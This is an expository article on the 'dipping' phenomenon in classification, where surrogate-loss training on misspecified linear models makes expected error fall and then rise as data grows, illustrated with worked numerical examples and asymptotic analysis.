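# The dipping phenomenon: classifiers whose error falls and then rises as training data grows

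## What is dipping, and how does it differ from other cases where more data hurts?

Dipping is a pattern in which a classifier's expected error falls as training data grows, reaches a minimum, then rises to a higher level and stays there, however much more data is added. It happens because the training algorithm minimises something other than the error rate and the model is too simple to fit the data, not because of an unlucky choice of examples. *The Dipping Phenomenon* (Loog and Duin, 2012) gave the pattern its name.

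### Errors and the losses that replace them

A spam filter, for example, represents each email as a list x of d numbers, such as word counts, and each email has a label y that is +1 for spam and −1 otherwise. The pairs (x, y) are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution P. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = a·x + b and predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 otherwise, so its decision boundary is a point when d = 1 and a straight line when d = 2. The error rate R is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new email drawn from P.

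The obvious way to train it would be to pick the a and b that make the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Almost nobody does this. The number of mistakes is flat nearly everywhere: shift the boundary slightly and usually no example changes sides, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. Finding the exact minimum is also NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, an easier function of the margin m = y·f(x). The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the score is far on the right side. Here are four common surrogates next to the plain error count, with their values at a few margins:

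| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error count (0-1) | 1 if m ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Squared loss is usually written as (f(x) − y)², which is equivalent when y is +1 or −1. All four surrogates are convex in a and b, so any local minimum of the training problem is also a global minimum.

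None of these four surrogate losses measures the number of mistakes, so a classifier that makes more mistakes can have a lower loss. Suppose classifier f puts nine of ten examples at margin 1 and the tenth at −5, while classifier g puts eight at margin 1 and two at −0.1. Then f makes one mistake and g makes two, but the total hinge loss is 6 for f and only 2.2 for g. The other three surrogate losses are also lower for g.

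### A curve averaged over training sets

Write S_n for a training set of n examples drawn independently from P, and A(S_n) for the classifier that a learning algorithm A returns after training on it. Its error rate is R(A(S_n)). That number depends on which examples happened to turn up, so the learning curve takes the average over all training sets of size n:

e(n) = E[R(A(S_n))]

The error rate for one particular sequence of training examples can rise even when the average over all training sets falls. Consider a rule that ignores x and always predicts the most frequent label in its training set, with a coin flip for ties. Suppose 70% of examples carry the label +1. If the first training example is a +1, the rule's error rate is 0.3. If the next two are −1 by bad luck, it rises to 0.7. Averaged over all training sets, the error rate falls from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.386 at n = 3 and 0.365 at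 n = 5, and it approaches 0.3 as n grows.

The average cannot be computed exactly from real data. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) name two popular ways to estimate it: testing on a held-out set, and cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn. They also consider it a good alternative to draw a random training set of the wanted size, test on the remaining examples, and average over many repetitions. A small bump in such an estimate may be noise, but dipping is a claim about the exact average, which has no sampling noise.

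### A lowest point that unlimited data cannot match

Let e(∞) be the value that e(n) approaches as n grows without limit. An algorithm dips on a problem P if e(n) < e(∞) for some finite n. The definition applies to an algorithm and a problem together, since the same algorithm may not dip on other data.

A case small enough to check by hand has one input and three possible examples. Half of the time x = 0 with label −1, a quarter of the time x = 1 with label +1, and a quarter of the time x = 9 with label +1. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 classifies every example correctly. Fitting a straight line f(x) = ax + b by squared loss with unlimited data gives roughly 0.175x − 0.439. This line crosses zero at x = 2.5, so the classifier mislabels every example at x = 1, and its error rate is 0.25. The distant examples at x = 9 cause this error. The line 2x − 1 fits the examples at 0 and 1 exactly, but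 it gives x = 9 a score of 17, which has a squared loss of 256 even though the predicted label is correct.

With only three training examples, the possible outcomes are few enough to list:

- In a quarter of training sets all the labels agree. The classifier then predicts that one label everywhere and is wrong half the time.
- In 9/32 of training sets both labels occur and every positive example is at x = 9. The cut-off lands at 4.5, for an error rate of 0.25.
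- In all the rest, the fitted line separates the classes perfectly.

The average is 1/8 + 9/128, or about 0.195. Three examples beat infinitely many.

According to Viering and Loog, dipping requires a misspecified model and a training objective that differs from the measure on the vertical axis of the learning curve. Every classifier that the algorithm can return belongs to one model class, and some member of that class, the error optimum, has the lowest error rate. If training on unlimited data leads to the error optimum, no smaller sample can do better. A dip therefore requires training to lead to a different member, the one with the lowest expected surrogate loss (the surrogate optimum), and this member must have a higher error rate.

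This gap closes if either ingredient is removed. An algorithm that minimised the error count would approach the error optimum, provided the model class is not so flexible that it can memorise anything. For the four losses above, if the class contains the function with the lowest surrogate loss of all functions, that function also makes the best possible decisions.

The linear model in the three-point example is misspecified because no straight line can produce the scores at which squared loss is lowest, which are −1 at x = 0 and +1 at both x = 1 and x = 9. A straight line can still draw the right boundary between the classes. Loog and Duin raised this possibility in 2012, pointing out that Fisher's linear discriminant (a classic method, equivalent to the squared-loss fit in the two-class case) sometimes fails to separate classes that a straight boundary could separate.

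Even when both conditions hold, dipping occurs only if small training sets produce, on average, classifiers with lower error than the surrogate optimum. This is hard to satisfy because the variation among small samples usually increases error.

### The belief that curves fall, and "smart" rules

Most people in the field do not expect more data to hurt. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, collected examples of this view. One textbook holds that the curve must start to fall once the training set outgrows the model's VC dimension, a measure of how many points the model can label in every possible way. Other authors call steady improvement conventional wisdom, and the review summary for a 2019 conference paper called it folk wisdom.

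Standard results in learning theory don't show that more data always helps, because they only give upper bounds on the loss. For a model class with finite VC dimension, the excess loss over the best member of the class stays below a bound that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) point out in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that the loss can still rise with n while staying below such a bound. The bound also applies to the loss that the algorithm minimises, so for a classifier trained on squared loss, it doesn't guarantee anything about the error rate.

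In their 1996 textbook on pattern recognition, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi called a rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as the number of training examples, n, grows, whatever the distribution. Being smart doesn't make a rule useful. The rule that ignores x and predicts the most frequent label is smart, while the far more useful nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is not.

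In their counterexample, one example in ten sits at exactly x = 0 with label +1, and the others are spread evenly between −1000 and 1000 with label −1. After one training example, the nearest-neighbour rule predicts that example's label everywhere, for an expected error of 0.18. After two, the expected error rises to 0.191, because when the two labels differ, everything closer to zero than to the other example gets the rare label, and that is always more than half the line. With many examples the error goes to zero, so the rule does not dip here despite this early rise. Failing to be smart is therefore a much milder fault than dipping, which a smart rule can never do.

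The three authors conjectured that no smart rule could also be universally consistent, meaning that its expected error approaches the lowest achievable value on every distribution. About 25 years later, Pestov (2021) refuted the conjecture in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* by constructing such a rule. A universally consistent rule can therefore have an expected error that never rises with more data, though the standard algorithms don't guarantee this.

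The 1996 book also contained a case in which maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting probability models, converges to the wrong classifier. The phenomenon had no name or picture until November 2012, when Loog and Duin, both at Delft University of Technology, presented three artificial problems at a pattern recognition workshop in Japan. In the simplest, one class lies between two halves of the other. They claimed that some classifiers do best at a finite sample size for structural reasons, so an analyst who sees such a curve should not blindly attribute it to chance. They chose the word "dipping" for curves with "a non-asymptotic, global minimum", to distinguish them from "peaking" curves, which have a local maximum.

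### Rises that recover

Peaking was discovered before dipping. Viering and Loog trace the first observation to 1989, in a version of Fisher's discriminant for data with more inputs than examples. As the training set grows, the error falls, rises to a sharp peak where the number of examples n is close to the number of inputs d, then falls again, typically reaching its lowest value with unlimited data. Instability appears to cause the peak. When n is close to d, a least-squares fit can match every noisy label exactly, but often only with extreme coefficients that vary greatly from one training set to the next. With more examples, the noise averages out.

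Peaking can occur even when the model is well specified. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolated the effect in one of the simplest settings, linear regression on inputs drawn from a symmetric Gaussian distribution. When the model is fit by gradient descent, its test error increases with added examples while the number of examples n is still below the input dimension d. The paper calls the effect sample-wise double descent, a newer name for peaking that researchers also use for deep neural networks.

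A peak and a dip can look the same on a plot that stops too early. An analyst who measured a peaking curve only up to n = d would see the error fall and then rise, but would miss the later recovery. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the error at large enough n to see whether it falls again.

A third kind of rise is harder to explain, because it involves neither the mismatch behind dipping nor the link to d behind peaking. Loog, Viering and Mey called an algorithm risk monotonic if one more training example never raises its expected loss, measured with the same loss that it minimises in training. They proved that linear models without the constant b lack this property for squared, absolute and hinge loss. For any sample size n, however large, there is a distribution on which the expected loss goes up from n to n + 1 examples.

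One example has a single input and two possible data points, both with target value 1. The common point is at x = 0.1, and the rare one, at x = 1, turns up once in 100,000 draws. The model is f(x) = hx under squared loss. A training set of only common points gives h = 10, which fits nearly all new data perfectly. A single rare point in a small training set pulls h down towards 1 and spoils the fit on the common point. As n grows, the chance that the training set includes a rare point rises in proportion, while the common points only slowly come to outweigh it. The formula gives an expected loss that rises by about a quarter between n = 1 and n = 99 and then falls.

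The error falls again because training and evaluation use the same loss. With unlimited data, the fit approaches the value of h with the lowest expected squared loss, which no fit to a small sample can beat. The error need not fall smoothly along the way. For absolute loss, the team found a saw-toothed curve that goes up and down for ever, and *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves* (Chen, Loog and Krijthe, 2022) later explained its shape.

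## How can a linear classifier get worse with more examples?

Squared loss fails on the three points at 0, 1 and 9, but hinge loss does not, because the line 2x − 1 gives every example a margin of at least 1 and so has zero hinge loss. A different design makes squared, hinge, logistic and exponential loss all fail. Its learning curve is simple enough to work out exactly, and it clearly falls before it rises.

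### A classifier with one number to learn

Imagine a market in which today's price move x serves to predict tomorrow's direction y, +1 for up and −1 for down. Nearly all moves are tiny, and they tend to continue the next day. One move in a hundred is a thousand times larger, and the price always turns back afterwards. Treat the examples as independent draws, with upward and downward moves equally likely. The market is invented, and so are its numbers:

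| Kind of example | x | Probability | x·y | Positive w | Negative w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, label agrees with the sign of x | ±0.001 | 0.69 | +0.001 | right | wrong |
| Near, label disagrees | ±0.001 | 0.30 | −0.001 | wrong | right |
| Far, label disagrees | ±1 | 0.01 | −1 | wrong | right |

The classifier predicts the sign of wx, where w is the only parameter it learns. Only the sign of w affects the predictions, not its size. If w is positive, the classifier predicts that every move continues, and if w is negative, that every move reverses. From the table, the error rate is 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 for a positive w and 0.69 for a negative w.

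The Bayes classifier predicts continuation after small moves and reversal after large ones, and its error rate is 0.30. No single w does both, so the model is misspecified, but only slightly. The best w has an error rate one percentage point higher than the Bayes classifier's.

### One sum fixes the sign of w

Write z = xy for the product of an example's input and its label. The margin of that example is y·wx = wz. If φ is the surrogate loss as a function of the margin, the total loss on n training examples is

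L(w) = φ(wz₁) + φ(wz₂) + … + φ(wzₙ)

and its slope at w = 0 is

L′(0) = φ′(0) · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The slope φ′(0) is negative for all four losses: −2 for squared loss, −1 for hinge and exponential loss, and −1/2 for logistic loss. If the sum of the z's is positive, L therefore slopes downwards at w = 0. Because L is convex, it is then higher everywhere to the left of zero than at zero, so its minimum lies at a positive w. (With logistic and exponential loss, L sometimes has no minimum because it keeps falling as w grows, but it falls in the same direction.) If the sum is negative, the same argument gives a negative w. If the sum is zero, w = 0 is a minimum and the classifier guesses at random.

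For any convex loss with a negative slope at zero, the fitted w therefore has the same sign as the sum of xᵢyᵢ. The error rate depends only on that sign, so all four losses have the same learning curve.

With unlimited data the average of z replaces the sum:

0.69 × 0.001 − 0.30 × 0.001 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.00961

It is negative, so all of these losses lead to the worse classifier. The fitted value of w is about −0.96 for squared loss, −1 for hinge, −3.2 for exponential and −3.9 for logistic, but the error rate is 0.69 in every case.

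### The whole curve

Up to n = 1000, one far example in the training set outweighs all the rest. The other examples number at most 999, and even if every one of them were near and had an agreeing label, they would contribute at most 0.999 to the sum, against −1 from the far one. So for an odd n below 1000, w comes out positive only when the training set has no far example and the near examples with agreeing labels are in the majority. The probability of this is

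qₙ = Σ C(n, k) · 0.69ᵏ · 0.30ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k above n/2,

where k counts the agreeing examples and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The learning curve follows:

e(n) = 0.31 qₙ + 0.69 (1 − qₙ) = 0.69 − 0.38 qₙ

For n = 3, the sum has two terms. The probability that all three examples agree is 0.69³ = 0.3285, and the probability that exactly two agree while the third is near and disagrees is 3 × 0.69² × 0.30 = 0.4285. Their sum is q₃ = 0.757, which gives e(3) = 0.402. The next table extends this calculation to larger n. Its last column gives the expected error of a rule that picks the sign of w by counting mistakes on the same training set.

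| n | Training sets with a far example | Expected error, any of the four losses | Expected error, counting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.402 | 0.397 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| 21 | 19% | 0.391 | 0.323 |
| 51 | 40% | 0.463 | 0.311 |
| 101 | 64% | 0.552 | 0.310 |
| 201 | 87% | 0.640 | 0.310 |
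| unlimited | 100% | 0.690 | 0.310 |

The expected error is lowest at n = 11. Even values of n do not change this, since each gives a slightly higher error than the odd value just before it. From 37 examples on, the expected error is higher than after a single example, and from 69 on it is higher than that of a coin toss.

Splitting qₙ into two factors explains the shape. The first is the probability that a training set contains no far example, which is 0.99ⁿ. The second is the probability that w is positive given that there is no far example. In that case each example agrees with probability 0.69/0.99, or about 0.70, and w is positive if most of them agree. The second factor rises from 0.70 at n = 1 to 0.92 at n = 11 and 0.97 at n = 21, because a majority among many noisy labels is more reliable than a single label, and this rise makes the error fall at first. But the second factor can't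 exceed 1, and most of its gain is over after about twenty examples. The first factor keeps shrinking by 1% with every new example, so qₙ eventually falls and the error rises.

The smooth rise in the table comes from averaging over training sets, so an analyst with a single training sequence would not see it. For any one sequence, the error rate is 0.31 or 0.69, apart from the occasional tie. A typical sequence settles at 0.31 within a few dozen examples, stays there until the first far example appears (after 100 examples on average), and then jumps to 0.69. It rarely returns to 0.31, because cancelling one far example takes about 2,500 more near examples, and about 25 more far examples arrive in that time.

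Under squared loss, a single far example can reverse the sign of w. Suppose the first eleven examples are all near, with eight agreeing and three not. The best w is the sum of the z's divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 0.005/0.000011, or about 455. It is this large because the inputs are tiny and the target scores are +1 and −1. With this w, a new far example has a margin of −455 and a squared loss of about 207,000, while the first eleven examples together have a loss of less than 9. Refitting on all twelve gives w = −0.995, and the classifier now gets the eight agreeing examples wrong instead of the other three.

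Counting mistakes avoids this problem because a misclassified far example adds only one mistake, however large its input. The values in the last column fall all the way to 0.31.

The point where the error starts to rise depends on how rare the far examples are. If they make up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, and near examples with disagreeing labels replace the rest, the expected error is lowest at n = 33, where it is 0.326, and its limit is still 0.69. An analyst with a few dozen examples would then have little reason to suspect that more data will raise the error. If fewer than about four in 10,000 examples are far, the average of z is positive, and unlimited data leads to the better classifier.

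Because of dipping, discarding arbitrary training examples sometimes lowers the expected error rate, as *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* (2017) points out. In the invented market, an analyst with 201 examples who kept 11 of them at random would lower the expected error from 0.640 to 0.378.

### A limit as bad as it can get

Removing the label noise from the near examples makes the limit much worse. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, used a distribution of this kind on four points. It has two settings, a small probability ν and a small distance M:

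| x | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | ν/2 |
| +1 | −1 | ν/2 |
| M | +1 | (1 − ν)/2 |
| −M | −1 | (1 − ν)/2 |

The best linear classifier predicts +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. It errs only on the two outer points, so its error rate is ν. The average of xy is (1 − ν)M − ν, which is negative if M is smaller than ν/(1 − ν). In that case, the sign argument gives a classifier that makes the opposite predictions, so its error rate is 1 − ν.

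The classifiers may also add a constant b to the score, but this doesn't reduce the expected loss. Flipping the signs of both x and y leaves the distribution unchanged, so b and −b have the same expected loss. Because the loss is convex, b = 0 does at least as well as either.

With ν = 0.01 and M = 0.001, the best classifier errs on 1% of cases, while the one that minimises the surrogate loss errs on 99%. Making ν smaller, and M smaller still, brings the second figure as close to 100% as one likes. Ben-David and colleagues state as a worst case that, for any convex loss and any positive ν, the classifier that minimises the loss can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 1 even when some linear classifier has an error rate of at most ν. They credit Philip Long and Rocco Servedio with essentially the same finding in 2008 for boosting, a method that builds a classifier by adding up many simple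 ones. The increase in error is smaller if some linear classifier keeps most examples well clear of its boundary, which the near points at ±M prevent here.

Their paper concerns the end point and not the route to it, but the route is easy to fill in. For ν = 0.01, M = 0.001, no constant b and n from 1 to 1000, w is positive exactly when the training set has no outer point, so

e(n) = 0.99 − 0.98 × 0.99ⁿ

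The expected error is 0.020 at n = 1, 0.113 at n = 11 and 0.635 at n = 101. It is lowest with a single example because the near labels have no noise for further examples to average out. In the invented market, the error fell gradually before rising only because 30% of the labels disagreed.

Viering and Loog call this an even stronger example than the problem of Loog and Duin, and its limiting error is indeed higher. But it is less worrying in one respect, because a classifier that gets 99% of new examples wrong also gets about 99% of its training examples wrong. Anyone who checked would notice and could reverse the predictions. Reversing them also works in the invented market, where it lowers the error from 0.69 to 0.31.

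### Loog and Duin's one-dimensional problem

Swapping the predicted classes does not help when the limiting error is one half. In Loog and Duin's simplest problem, one class lies between two halves of the other. The best single cut-off lies between the middle class and one of the outer halves, and it misclassifies the other outer half.

According to Viering and Loog, four familiar classifiers dip on this problem:

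- the support vector machine, which minimises hinge loss plus a penalty on large coefficients
- logistic regression, which minimises logistic loss
- linear discriminant analysis, which models the classes as bell curves of equal width and derives the boundary from them
- the pseudo-Fisher discriminant, a squared-loss fit that picks the smallest coefficients when several fits are equally good.

With unlimited data, the trained linear classifier's boundary lies around x = 0, in the middle of the inner class. Two training examples, one from each class, can be enough to find the linear classifier with the lowest error rate. Viering and Loog have published code that reproduces the curve.

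In a version with made-up ranges, the inner class is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the outer class, equally frequent, is spread evenly over −5 to −3 and 3 to 5. A boundary at x = 0 cuts both classes in half, so it misclassifies half of all cases whichever side it assigns to the outer class. A boundary between 1 and 3 that assigns the right side to the outer class misclassifies only the left half of that class, which is a quarter of all cases.

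When a support vector machine or the pseudo-Fisher discriminant is trained on two examples, the labels differ half of the time. Both methods then put the boundary midway between the examples. One example lies within 1 of zero and the other lies between 3 and 5 from zero, so the midpoint always falls in the gap between the classes, and the error rate is 0.25. If the labels are the same, the classifier predicts that label everywhere and has an error rate of 0.5. The average error rate is 0.375, which is better than the 0.5 of a boundary at the centre.

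The reason is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis, which places the boundary midway between the two class averages when the classes are equally frequent. In a large sample from this version, both averages are close to zero because the two halves of the outer class cancel out. If a small sample contains only one outer example, there is nothing to cancel it. The outer class's average is then that single point, which lies on one side and happens to produce a good boundary, so the small sample does better because it is unrepresentative.

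This mechanism differs from that of the far examples. Nothing here is rare or extreme, and the labels have no noise.

### When a straight boundary is the best of all

In Loog and Duin's problem, the invented market and Ben-David and colleagues' distribution, no linear classifier matches the Bayes classifier. But checking that a straight boundary is the right shape isn't enough to rule out trouble, as the three points at 0, 1 and 9 show for squared loss. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) extends this warning to the other convex losses.

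Suppose a linear classifier in d dimensions uses scores w·x, with no constant term, and some direction w* gives the Bayes classifier. For any margin-based convex loss with a negative slope at zero, there are distributions on which the w that minimizes the expected loss has a higher error rate than w*. The angle between this w and w* can be made as close to 90 degrees as one likes.

One dimension is too few for this. If the likelier label always agrees with the sign of w*x, then the average of w*xy is positive, and by the sign argument the fitted w has the same sign as w*. In two dimensions the fit has more ways to go wrong. Here is a small case, again with made-up numbers. It has three equally common kinds of input, each with a mirror image on the other side of the origin that has the opposite label:

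| Input | How often the label agrees with the sign of the first coordinate | Error of the best classifier | Error of the squared-loss fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| (0.01, −1) | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (10, 0) | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The more likely label always matches the sign of the first coordinate, so w* = (1, 0) gives the Bayes classifier, with an error rate of 0.267. The squared-loss fit with unlimited data is w = (0.020, 0.40), about 87 degrees away from w*, and has an error rate of 0.333. It relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, which doesn't affect which label is more likely.

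The third input keeps the first coefficient small. Its label is positive only 60% of the time, so the score that minimizes squared loss there is 0.2, and with a first coordinate of 10 that requires a coefficient of about 0.02. The first coordinate then adds almost nothing to the score at the other two inputs, where the best scores are 1 and 0.2. The fit has to approximate both using the second coordinate, which produces a negative score at (0.01, −1), where a positive one would be right more often. The fitted boundary is wrong even though the right one was available, because a linear model cannot match the varying certainty of the labels.

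Cheng and Duchi's result is about unlimited data and doesn't establish that small samples do better on any of these distributions.

### Choosing between two constants

The oldest of these examples comes from "The Maximum Likelihood Principle", a chapter in the textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996). The labels are 0 and 1 here, not −1 and +1. The model class contains just two functions, and both ignore the input. Model A gives label 1 a probability of 0.45, so it always predicts 0. Model B gives label 1 a probability of 0.95, so it always predicts 1. Maximum likelihood selects the model under which the observed labels are more probable.

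In the distribution they chose, the input is also 0 or 1:

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Input 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

Label 1 has a total probability of 5/9, so B errs on 4/9 of cases and A on 5/9. A classifier that simply copied the input would do better than both, with an error rate of 1/3, but the class doesn't contain it. Between the two models on offer, the average log-likelihood per example is

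- for A: (5/9) ln 0.45 + (4/9) ln 0.55 = −0.71
- for B: (5/9) ln 0.95 + (4/9) ln 0.05 = −1.36

With enough data, maximum likelihood is certain to choose A, the worse classifier, because the true share of label 1, 0.556, is much closer to A's estimate of 0.45 than to B's 0.95. But the predicted label depends only on which side of one half the estimate is on, and A's is on the wrong side. B's estimate is on the right side but far too high, so each label 0 adds ln 0.05, or about −3, to B's log-likelihood.

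Loog and Viering describe this as a very simple case of dipping, in which the learner estimates only the prior probability of a class. Maximum likelihood picks B only when more than 76.2% of the training labels are 1. After one example this happens with probability 5/9, and the expected error is 0.494. The error rises to 0.521 after two examples, 0.537 after three and 0.545 after four, then falls to 0.526 after five, because four 1s out of five labels are enough to pick B. It approaches 0.556 as the sample grows. No sample size gives a lower expected error than one example, after which the learner picks B, the better model, more than half the time.

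Adding the constant 5/9 to the class would solve the problem. Maximum likelihood would then converge to that constant and predict 1, as B does.

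## Why does the fit move away from the classifier with the fewest errors?

A training example affects a linear classifier through the slope of its loss. Take a score f(x) = ax + b and a loss φ(m), where m = y·f(x) is the margin, and call −φ′(m) the pull of the example. A positive pull pushes the example's score towards its label, and a negative pull pushes it back. At the minimum of the training loss the pushes cancel:

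average of (pull × y) = 0, and average of (pull × y × x) = 0.

The one condition fixes b and the other fixes a. The pull depends on the loss:

| Loss | Pull at m = −10 | m = −1 | m = 0.5 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 22 | 4 | 1 | −4 | −18 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Exponential | 22,026 | 2.72 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

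Counting errors gives every mistake the same weight, whatever its distance, which no convex loss with a negative slope at zero can do. Convexity means that the pull never weakens as the margin becomes more negative, so the loss on a mistake grows at least in proportion to its distance. With hinge and logistic loss the pull is at most 1, but the condition for a multiplies it by x, so a distant mistake can still have a large effect on the fit. That is why one move of size 1 outweighed hundreds of moves of size 0.001 in the invented market.

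Squared and exponential loss have no upper bound. In the worst cases that Ben-David and colleagues construct, points misclassified far from the decision boundary affect hinge and logistic loss least, squared hinge loss more, and exponential loss far more.

Squared loss in particular also penalizes margins above 1, so an example that is correct by a wide margin pulls its own score back towards the boundary.

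### A threshold on the wrong side of 45% of the data

Three points show the difference. Half of all examples have label −1 and lie at x = −1. The other half have label +1, with 45% of all examples at x = 1 and the remaining 5% at x = 26. A threshold at 0 makes no errors. The least-squares fit with unlimited data is f(x) = 0.0678(x − 1.25), which puts the threshold at 1.25 and gets everything at x = 1 wrong, for an error rate of 0.45. Here is how the pushes balance at that fit:

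| x | Label | Probability | Score | Probability × pull × y | The same × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.153 | −0.847 | +0.847 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.45 | −0.017 | +0.915 | +0.915 |
| 26 | +1 | 0.05 | 1.678 | −0.068 | −1.763 |

The points in the last column, at x = 26, determine the slope of the line. A steeper line would fit the other 95% of the data better. The points at x = 26 are on the correct side of the threshold, but they still flatten the line because their score of 1.678 is above the target of 1.

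Linear discriminant analysis and the nearest-mean classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer average, also give this threshold. Both put it midway between the class averages of −1 and 3.5. If the far positive points lay at X instead of 26, the threshold would be (X − 1)/20, which exceeds 1 when X exceeds 21. Moving 5% of the examples from 20 to 22, farther onto the positive side, therefore raises the error rate from 0 to 0.45.

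Minimizing hinge loss separates the classes here, as it does with the points at 0, 1 and 9. The line f(x) = x has zero hinge loss, and every line with zero hinge loss separates the classes. Logistic and exponential loss have no minimum here, but they approach zero only along lines that separate the classes.

Whether a model is misspecified depends on the loss as well as the data. The linear model here is misspecified for squared loss, for the same reason as with the points at 0, 1 and 9, but it is well specified for hinge loss because no function does better than the line f(x) = x. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, which is false here because one class has a cluster 25 units from the rest.

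### Where the fit ends up, and how widely it scatters

The vector θ holds the classifier's parameters. For any fixed θ, the average loss on the training set approaches the expected loss as n grows. Under fairly mild conditions, the θ with the lowest training loss then approaches the surrogate optimum θ*, which has the lowest expected loss, even if the model is not true.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) examines what maximum likelihood converges to when the true distribution lies outside the model. According to White, Robert Berk and Peter Huber were apparently the first to consider this question, independently of each other. Huber's 1967 conditions are very general and guarantee a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. White warned that this limit may not be the quantity an analyst cares about.

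In a review of White's later book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi described the weaker goal as convergence to "the best approximation to the truth". For a classifier, the training loss determines which approximation is best, and an analyst who counts errors may rank the candidates differently.

Any one training set gives a fit θ̂ that misses θ* by a random amount. In large samples the miss is roughly normal, with a covariance of V/n, where

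V = H⁻¹ J H⁻¹.

H is the average curvature of the surrogate loss at θ*, and J is the covariance of the slope that a single example contributes. V is called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is a correct likelihood, H and J are equal and V reduces to H⁻¹. If the model is misspecified, the usual formula, H⁻¹, gives the wrong spread. White found that this makes the standard significance tests invalid and supplied replacements.

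More data therefore makes the fits cluster more tightly around θ*, which is a threshold of 1.25 in the three-point example.

### From scatter to expected error

The next step is to translate scatter in θ into errors. Write δ = θ̂ − θ* for the miss, and expand the error rate R around the surrogate optimum:

R(θ̂) ≈ R(θ*) + g·δ + ½ δᵀKδ.

Here g is the gradient of the error rate at θ*, and K is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now average over training sets. The average miss is not exactly zero for most methods. It shrinks like β/n, where β is a constant vector that measures bias. The average of δδᵀ is about V/n. This gives

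e(n) ≈ R(θ*) + (1/n) · [ g·β + ½ tr(KV) ],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Whether the learning curve approaches its limit from above or below depends on the sign of the bracket.

Suppose first that θ* also minimises the error rate, and that R is smooth there. Then g is zero, so the bias has no effect at this order. R does not curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, so K has no negative eigenvalues. V has none either, because it is a covariance matrix. The trace of the product of two such matrices is never negative, so the bracket is zero or positive and the error curve falls as usual.

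A negative bracket means that e(n) lies below R(θ*) for every large enough n. This is dipping, and it can happen only when θ* is not a minimum of the error rate. A positive bracket doesn't rule out dipping, because it describes the curve only at large n. The error could still be below the limit at some small n, then rise above it and fall back toward it.

Keinosuke Fukunaga and Raymond Hayes, engineers at Purdue University, used most of this expansion in the late 1980s to predict how much a classifier's error increases when it learns from few examples. They expanded a general function of estimated parameters to second order in *Statistical Classifier Design and Evaluation* (1988) and presented the approach again in a journal paper, *Effects of sample size in classifier design* (1989). They assumed unbiased estimates, so their formula contains the trace term but not g·β. For classifiers built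 from class averages and covariances, they derived an expected error of ε + c/N, where N is the number of training examples per class and c is a constant that depends on the distribution.

Fukunaga and Hayes tried the method on radar readings of a Camaro and a Dodge van on a turntable, with 66 measurements per reading. A quadratic classifier, which allows curved boundaries, had an error of 25.4% with 360 training readings per vehicle and 21.4% with 720. Solving the two equations gives ε = 17.4%, the predicted error with unlimited data. Training on 4,400 readings gave 17.2%, which they took as confirmation. The agreement is good but slightly weaker than it looks, because the same line predicts about 18% at 4,400 readings.

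In that experiment c was positive. Fukunaga and Hayes proved that c must be positive when the limiting classifier is the Bayes classifier, since every deviation from it adds errors. They also explained that an example on the Bayes classifier's boundary is equally likely to come from either class, so a small shift of the boundary adds about as many errors as it removes. If the limiting boundary lies elsewhere, the two classes aren't equally likely along it, and a shift in one direction removes more errors than it adds.

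This also changes how much the error rate varies between training sets. For a Bayes classifier, the variance due to the training sample shrinks like 1/N². Without that balance, it can shrink as slowly as 1/N, because each small deviation in the fit directly raises or lowers the error rate through the gradient g.

The bias term β comes from a different line of work. O'Neill (1994), in *The Bias of Estimating Equations with Application to the Error Rate*, derived a general expression for it and used that to calculate the error rate of logistic regression in two cases where its model is false. The paper reports that the method was very robust in both cases. This result helps balance the examples built to fail, because it shows that a false model makes a rise in error possible, but the bracket may still be positive or the effect tiny.

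### Why scattered fits can do better

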